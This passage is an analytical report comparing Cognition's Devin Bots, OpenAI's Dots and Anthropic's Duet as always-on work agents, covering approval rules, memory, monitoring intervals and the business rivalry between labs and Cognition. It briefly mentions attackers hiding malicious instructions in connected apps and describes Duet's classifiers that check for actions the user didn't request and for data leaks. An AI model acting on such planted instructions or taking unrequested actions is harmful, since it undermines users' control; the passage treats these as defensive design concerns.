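The time horizon of the model inside a Bot is also a poor guide to how well the Bot would handle a long project. The Bot's memory, tests and reviews could let it finish projects that the model alone can't, but it could also do worse than the model if it divides the work badly or acts on an outdated note. An outside tester could compare the two by giving the same long projects to a Bot and to a single agent with the same models and budget, then changing the requirements every few days.

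## How OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet compare

OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet can help with a whole working day, while Devin Bots are mainly for software projects. A company choosing among them must decide whether it wants an agent that follows one person's inbox and calendar or one that works with a software team.

### OpenAI's Dots

OpenAI announced Dots on September 29, 2026, seven weeks before Cognition launched Bots. Dots runs on a computer in the cloud, so it can keep working after its user closes their laptop, and it connects to more than 4,000 apps. Shao reports that Dots also works with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to run teams of agents on software tasks.

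The long list of apps would help a small business, because information about its software often arrives outside the repository. The online shop might get an email from a customer who paid too much, a warning from its payment company and a question from its puzzled accountant, all caused by the same bug. An agent connected to all three sources could notice the link. But each connection also gives attackers another place to hide malicious instructions. The number of apps also doesn't show how much Dots can do in each one.

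Users set rules for what Dots may do alone and what needs their approval. The shop's owner could let it read complaints and start Codex on a repair, but require approval before it merges code or answers a customer. This suits a business with one owner. In a company with 200 engineers, everyone might set different rules, so an administrator would want a way to impose common ones.

Early testers found that Dots asked for permission repeatedly and missed messages. Users can prevent some of the requests by loosening the rules, but they must then decide in advance which actions are safe. Missed messages are harder to work around. Suppose an agent misses one message in 50 (an invented rate) and its owner sends it 30 during a month-long project. The chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. If that message was "don't release the new checkout before the holidays", the owner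 may not learn that the agent missed it until customers complain.

OpenAI opened Dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers on December 2, so many more people can now try it. The early testers used an older version, and OpenAI may have fixed some of the problems they found.

### Anthropic's Duet

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (October 21, 2026) describes Duet as an app for professionals and small business owners who have too much to keep track of. Each morning it sends a short brief on the most important items in the user's connected apps. It monitors those apps during the day and messages the user when something needs attention. Users can also give it tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, making a sales forecast or building a web app.

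Duet has a virtual machine with its own browser, so it can work while the user's phone and computer are off, according to DoNews' *Claude推出主动型Agent Duet，满脑子还是上班*. It takes over the memory, skills and connected apps from the user's Claude account. Anthropic designed it around one model, Claude Opus 5.5, and users can't choose another, as Jeroen Vonk notes in the blog post *I can't try Claude Duet yet, so I'm building my own* (2026). Users can open separate channels for different topics, which all share the same memory.

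With shared memory, the owner doesn't have to explain the shop again in every channel, but a note is also more likely to appear in the wrong place. If the owner tells Duet in a finance channel that the shop may drop its Android app next year, Duet might mention this while preparing a document for the Android developer.

Coding is a small part of how Anthropic presents Duet. Shao reports that Duet can integrate with Claude Code, and the integration may resemble Dispatch, an earlier Anthropic feature. Dispatch keeps one ongoing conversation and sends each task either to Claude Code or to Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork breaks off the laptop and onto your phone*. It is unclear whether Duet can run a whole team of Claude Code agents.

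Dotson (2026) reports in *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals* that Karan Ahuja, who leads the Duet team, uses Duet to schedule user interviews and ship code. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team talks through to-do lists with it on walks. Both examples come from Duet's maker, and shipping some code is a much smaller job than managing a project for weeks.

#### What Duet does without asking

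Duet reads, drafts and prepares things on its own. Before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes something, it shows the user exactly what it will do and waits for approval. It won't trade securities even if the user agrees. Duet needs the user's explicit permission to pass on health or financial information, and it refuses to handle credit card numbers and identity documents, according to DoNews.

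Anthropic backs these rules with several safeguards. It says Duet never directly sees passwords or sign-in tokens. A *classifier*, a model that sorts its input into categories, checks Duet's actions to stop it from taking steps the user didn't ask for. Another checks each message for leaks of sensitive information. An outside firm tried to break into the system before launch, and Anthropic pays outsiders who report security flaws.

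Anthropic set most of these limits itself, while OpenAI leaves more of them to the user and Cognition leaves more to a company's administrators. Fixed limits protect busy owners who never open the settings page. However, Anthropic wrote its limits for office work. Its published examples cover sending, paying, signing and deleting, but not the decisions that matter most in software, such as merging a pull request, which can do more damage than sending an email.

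Dotson also reports Anthropic's admission that Duet may misread a conversation or misjudge what is urgent, and that it can't show its browser to the user. A Devin agent records itself testing an app, so a reviewer can watch it pay for a $50 order. With Duet, the owner would have to rely on a written report or test the checkout themselves.

#### Who can use it

Duet is still a *research preview*, an early version offered to a limited group to find out how people use it and where it fails. It is open only to US subscribers to Claude's Pro and Max plans, who must join a waitlist. Anthropic sends invitations in waves and excludes Team and Enterprise accounts for now, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Claude Duet Requires Approval for Sensitive Actions* (2026). As of November 12, Anthropic's release notes listed no wider release.

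Vonk, who can't join because of living in the Netherlands, is building a substitute from Claude's scheduled tasks and several agents with different jobs. Since one person can attempt this with products already on sale, the idea of a proactive agent seems fairly easy to copy, though making one reliable is probably harder.

Duet costs nothing extra, but its work counts toward the same usage limits as the subscriber's other use of Claude. In the spring, the Pro plan started at $17 a month and Max cost $100 or $200, according to VentureBeat. A long coding job could therefore use up the allowance the subscriber needs for other work.

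### The three products side by side

The table shows the position on December 5, 2026, and marks unconfirmed details as unknown.

| | Devin Bots | Dots | Duet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended user | Software teams | People with work spread across many apps | Professionals and small business owners |
| Models | Several labs' models and Cognition's own | Presumably OpenAI's own | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Where the agent runs | Separate cloud computers | Cloud computer | Cloud virtual machine |
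| Memory | Each Bot has its own | Unknown | Carried over from the user's Claude account |
| Messaging | Slack, text message, phone, web app | Unknown | Its own app and the Claude website, by text or voice |
| Coding agents it can direct | Teams of Devin agents | Teams of Codex agents | Claude Code; number of agents unknown |
| Administrators' controls | Repositories, tools, network access, budget | Unknown; users set approval rules | No Team or Enterprise version yet |
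| Price | Unknown for Bots; paid Devin plans start at $20 a month | Open to Plus subscribers; any extra charge unknown | Included in Pro and Max |
| Availability | On sale since November 17 | Plus subscribers since December 2 | US waitlist since October 21 |

For a company, the biggest difference is who the agent works for. Duet inherits one person's account and memory, while several colleagues can share a Bot and instruct it in the same channel. If the company's only developer falls ill, a colleague can ask the Bot what is unfinished. A Duet managing the work from the developer's account would be much less useful to the others.

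### Keeping a mobile app working

Suppose the shop now has an iPhone app and an Android app, and asks each agent to "keep both apps working and up to date." Three things happen over the next month. The example is based on what each product is described as able to do, so it can't show how reliably any of them would do it.

A general-purpose agent has an advantage with news such as an app store deadline. If Google emails the shop's owner that the Android app must support a newer version of Android by a certain date, Duet would probably include this in its morning brief. Dots could also find the email if it has access to the inbox. The Bot works with the developers in Slack and might not learn of the deadline unless someone forwards the email, connects the inbox or gives the Bot a standing job of checking Google's requirements.

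If the iPhone app starts crashing, the Bot can receive an automatic alert and start a Devin agent within minutes. Duet checks its apps only every few hours. According to DoNews, Anthropic avoids constant checking because it would use up a subscriber's allowance much faster. Muse, Meta's personal agent, checks about every 30 minutes.

An agent that checks every *T* hours makes 24/*T* checks a day, and a new problem waits an average of *T*/2 hours for the next check.

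| Time between checks | Checks a day | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 6 | 2 hours |
| 1 hour | 24 | 30 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 48 | 15 minutes |

Halving the wait between checks doubles the number of checks, and most of them find nothing. An alert avoids this tradeoff because the agent uses no computing until something goes wrong. A morning brief can wait two hours, but a shop whose app crashes at the payment screen loses sales throughout those two hours.

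After noticing the crash, the agent has to reproduce it. Apple's iPhone simulator runs only on a Mac. Devin agents can use Mac virtual machines in the cloud. Claude Code can also run and test an app in the simulator, but according to Anthropic's documentation, it needs Claude's desktop app and Xcode, Apple's software for building apps, so the owner may have to leave a Mac switched on. Dots could have the same problem if its cloud computer isn't a Mac.

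For example, a developer adds a page to the iPhone app where customers can return an item, and the Android app, which is in a separate repository, needs one too. Codex has supported several repositories in one project since July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*. It can also review pull requests in a side panel. Any of the three coding agents could probably write the page.

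The difference is more likely to show when a question comes up about the Android version, such as whether customers should print a return label or show a code at the post office. The Bot can ask the designer in Slack, while Duet would ask the owner, who might have to get the answer from the designer. Relaying questions this way is no trouble for a shop with three employees, but it would be tedious for a company that changes its apps every day.

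An owner who mainly needs to hear about deadlines and occasional faults could reasonably choose Dots or Duet. A team that releases new features every week would get more from a Devin Bot's alerts, shared conversations and Mac virtual machines. Some companies may want both, with a general agent that reads the owner's email and passes software problems to a Bot.

### Anthropic's closest equivalent to a Bot

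Claude Tag, another Anthropic agent, is in some ways more similar to Bots than Duet is, though Fortune presents Duet as the rival. Anthropic launched Claude Tag on June 23, 2026, for Team and Enterprise customers. According to Quartz (2026), it joins a company's Slack as a team member, takes tasks from anyone who tags it, and can monitor channels and act without a prompt.

The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, an always-on AI teammate* describes an agent whose memory spans channels and whose access is limited by administrators. The article presents the product as Anthropic's bet that an agent always present in Slack will pick up the company knowledge it needs to be useful. Cognition is making much the same bet with Bots.

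Anthropic sells most of the other parts of a Bot too:

| Part of a Bot's job | Nearest Anthropic product | Introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Write and test code | Claude Code | 2025 |
| Send tasks to a coding agent from one ongoing conversation | Dispatch | March 2026 |
| Work with colleagues in Slack | Claude Tag | June 2026 |
| Bring problems to someone's attention | Duet | October 2026 |
| Review, fix and approve pull requests | Claude Ship | November 2026 |

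A customer would have to set these products up and make them work together, which is what Cognition wants companies to pay it to do. But Anthropic could combine them itself, and it is also helping others build similar agents. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide published four days before the launch of Bots, describes the basic parts of an agent that runs indefinitely and decides when to act.

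### Whether Bots are among the first of their kind

Shao calls Devin Bots "some of the first" persistent agents designed specifically for software development. Dots and Duet are consistent with this claim because both are general-purpose. Products from xAI and Cursor are a better test of it.

xAI introduced Team Bots in September 2026, two months before Cognition launched a product with a similar name. If xAI designed them as general assistants for a team, Shao's statement stands. If it designed them mainly for programmers, Cognition was at least two months behind.

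Cursor's agents are a more serious challenge, since Cursor has always been a tool for writing software. In January 2026 it described an experiment in which planning agents divided up the job of building a web browser, and hundreds of agents worked on it for close to a week. In March it added automations, which start an agent in the cloud on a schedule or after an event such as a Slack message. Cursor therefore had coding agents that managed other agents, and some that started without a prompt, well before November.

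A Bot combines both abilities and keeps the same responsibility from one job to the next. By that narrow definition, Bots may well be among the first. The broader idea of an always-on agent for software is older, and Cognition had launched one, Devin Oncall, a month earlier. Shao's cautious wording is therefore fair, but it would be wrong to call Bots "the first".

Launching early gives a company little advantage if competitors can copy the product within months. Their ability to do that depends partly on who will profit as AI models improve, which is disputed.

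### Wu's case for the product around the model

Wu told Shao that he disagrees with the idea that AI will become so capable that "nothing else will matter at all," though some people in Silicon Valley expect better models to displace the companies that build products on them. His reasoning starts from how engineers at Cognition work together, which includes discussing requirements, drawing on whiteboards and trying out what a colleague has built. One typed sentence is enough to direct an agent that can do only small jobs, but if an agent can build a whole app, people need to tell it what to optimize, how the team organizes its work and when to send updates, and they need good ways to inspect the result.

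The argument is convincing that customers will need such a product, because better models won't know that the shop promised free shipping based on the price before discounts unless someone tells them. But customers could get that product from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Wu's answer is that Cognition isn't tied to one lab's models. There is some good evidence that this helps. In Cognition's own tests, combining models cut the cost of a task by 47% compared with using Fable 5.1 alone. The best model also changes often. Anthropic's release notes list 11 model launches between February and early October 2026, and a Bot can switch to a newer model from any lab without its owner changing products.

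A broader choice of models also protects customers when one becomes unavailable. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 on June 12, three days after launching it, and restored access on July 1. During those 19 days, a company that used only Anthropic's products had to fall back on an older Claude model. A product that works with several labs could also offer a competitor's best model.

Cognition's sales also support Wu's argument. Its revenue run-rate nearly tripled between May and December, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept improving their own coding agents. If better models were making Devin unnecessary, its growth should have slowed. However, Cognition pays some of that revenue to the labs whose models Devin uses.

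The Next Web reports that coding made up only 8.7% of sessions in Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, in usage data the company released in July. That leaves room for a specialized coding agent, but programmers may prefer Claude Code, which Anthropic also sells. The figure is therefore better evidence for separate coding products than for buying one from Cognition.

### Suppliers that are also competitors

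Shao describes the opposing case, in which better models from OpenAI and Anthropic make Devin more capable, but improvements to Codex and Claude Code give customers less reason to also pay for Devin.

The labs can add features that Cognition already sells. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026), published six days after Bots launched, presented a service that reviews pull requests, fixes them and approves those a team's policy allows. Cognition's Devin Review, Auto-Fix and Autoapprover together do the same. Unlike Cognition, Anthropic doesn't have to buy the model at list price.

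That matters because a lab can also set the price of its own agents. A Claude Max subscriber pays up to $200 a month for Duet, Claude Code and everything else in the plan. At list prices, Fable 5.1 cost $2.68 for a typical task on Cognition's benchmark, so $200 would buy about 75 tasks. If Anthropic's usage limits let a subscriber do 150, Cognition would pay about $400 for the same model use, before adding any charge of its own. Combining models could reduce that to about $215, still more than the subscription. In October, Anthropic also began including monthly credits in its Max and Team plans, which customers can spend on running their own agents.

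The labs get to use their new models first. Jarred Sumner, who works for Anthropic, rewrote Bun with an early version of Fable 5. Early access gives Anthropic time to adapt Claude Code to a model before competitors can buy it. This may matter because a new model can force a company to rebuild its product. At an Anthropic event in May, Cognition's Walden Yan and speakers from two other companies that build on AI models each described rewriting their product after a big improvement in models, according to InfoQ (2026).

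The two companies also work together. Anthropic put Cognition on stage at the same event because Devin's success brings it a lot of Claude sales. Every hour that a Bot keeps five agents working on an Anthropic model, Anthropic earns revenue from a customer it didn't have to find. A lab that drove Cognition out of business would lose those sales, and some of the customers might move to another lab's agent.

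But a supplier can still restrict access for a customer it considers too close to a competitor. In June 2025, Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's direct access to Claude models while OpenAI was reportedly trying to buy the company. Cognition bought Windsurf the following month and regained that access.

Buying models from several labs protects Cognition well against any one of them, but not against a general rise in prices or against all of them selling cheap agents of their own. Suppose, using invented figures, that Cognition receives $100 from a customer, pays $50 for outside models and $30 for everything else, and keeps $20. If all its model suppliers raise prices by 20%, its model bill rises to $60 and its profit halves to $10. If only the lab that supplies half of its models raises prices by 20%, the bill rises to $55 and Cognition keeps $15, or the full $20 if it can move that work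 to another lab at the old price.

### What SpaceX's purchase of Cursor shows

SpaceX's purchase of Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, at a $60 billion valuation supports Wu's view that a coding product can be extremely valuable even though other companies make many of the best models. SpaceX had bought an AI lab, xAI, in February and could have built its own coding tool, but it bought one that programmers already used.

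The deal also fits the opposing view, because Cursor gave up its independence. It now belongs to a company that makes models and could get that company's models at cost, which Cognition can't do with Claude or GPT. Cursor's owners may have concluded that a coding product is safer inside such a company, or the $60 billion may have been enough reason to sell.

The purchase could even help Cognition. OpenAI and Anthropic may be less willing to give a SpaceX company good prices or early access to their models, and SpaceX has a reason to favor xAI's models. Customers who want a coding agent without ties to a model maker now have fewer large companies to choose from. Cognition's December valuation of $78 billion, well above the price of Anysphere, suggests that investors value its independence, though they may just expect it to grow faster.

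Cognition is also reducing its dependence by training its own models. It starts from other companies' models, but a supplier can't switch off a copy that already runs on Cognition's machines. These models may be good enough for routine code, but they fall well behind on hard tasks, so a Bot without access to outside models would struggle most with the difficult work that customers have the best reason to pay for.
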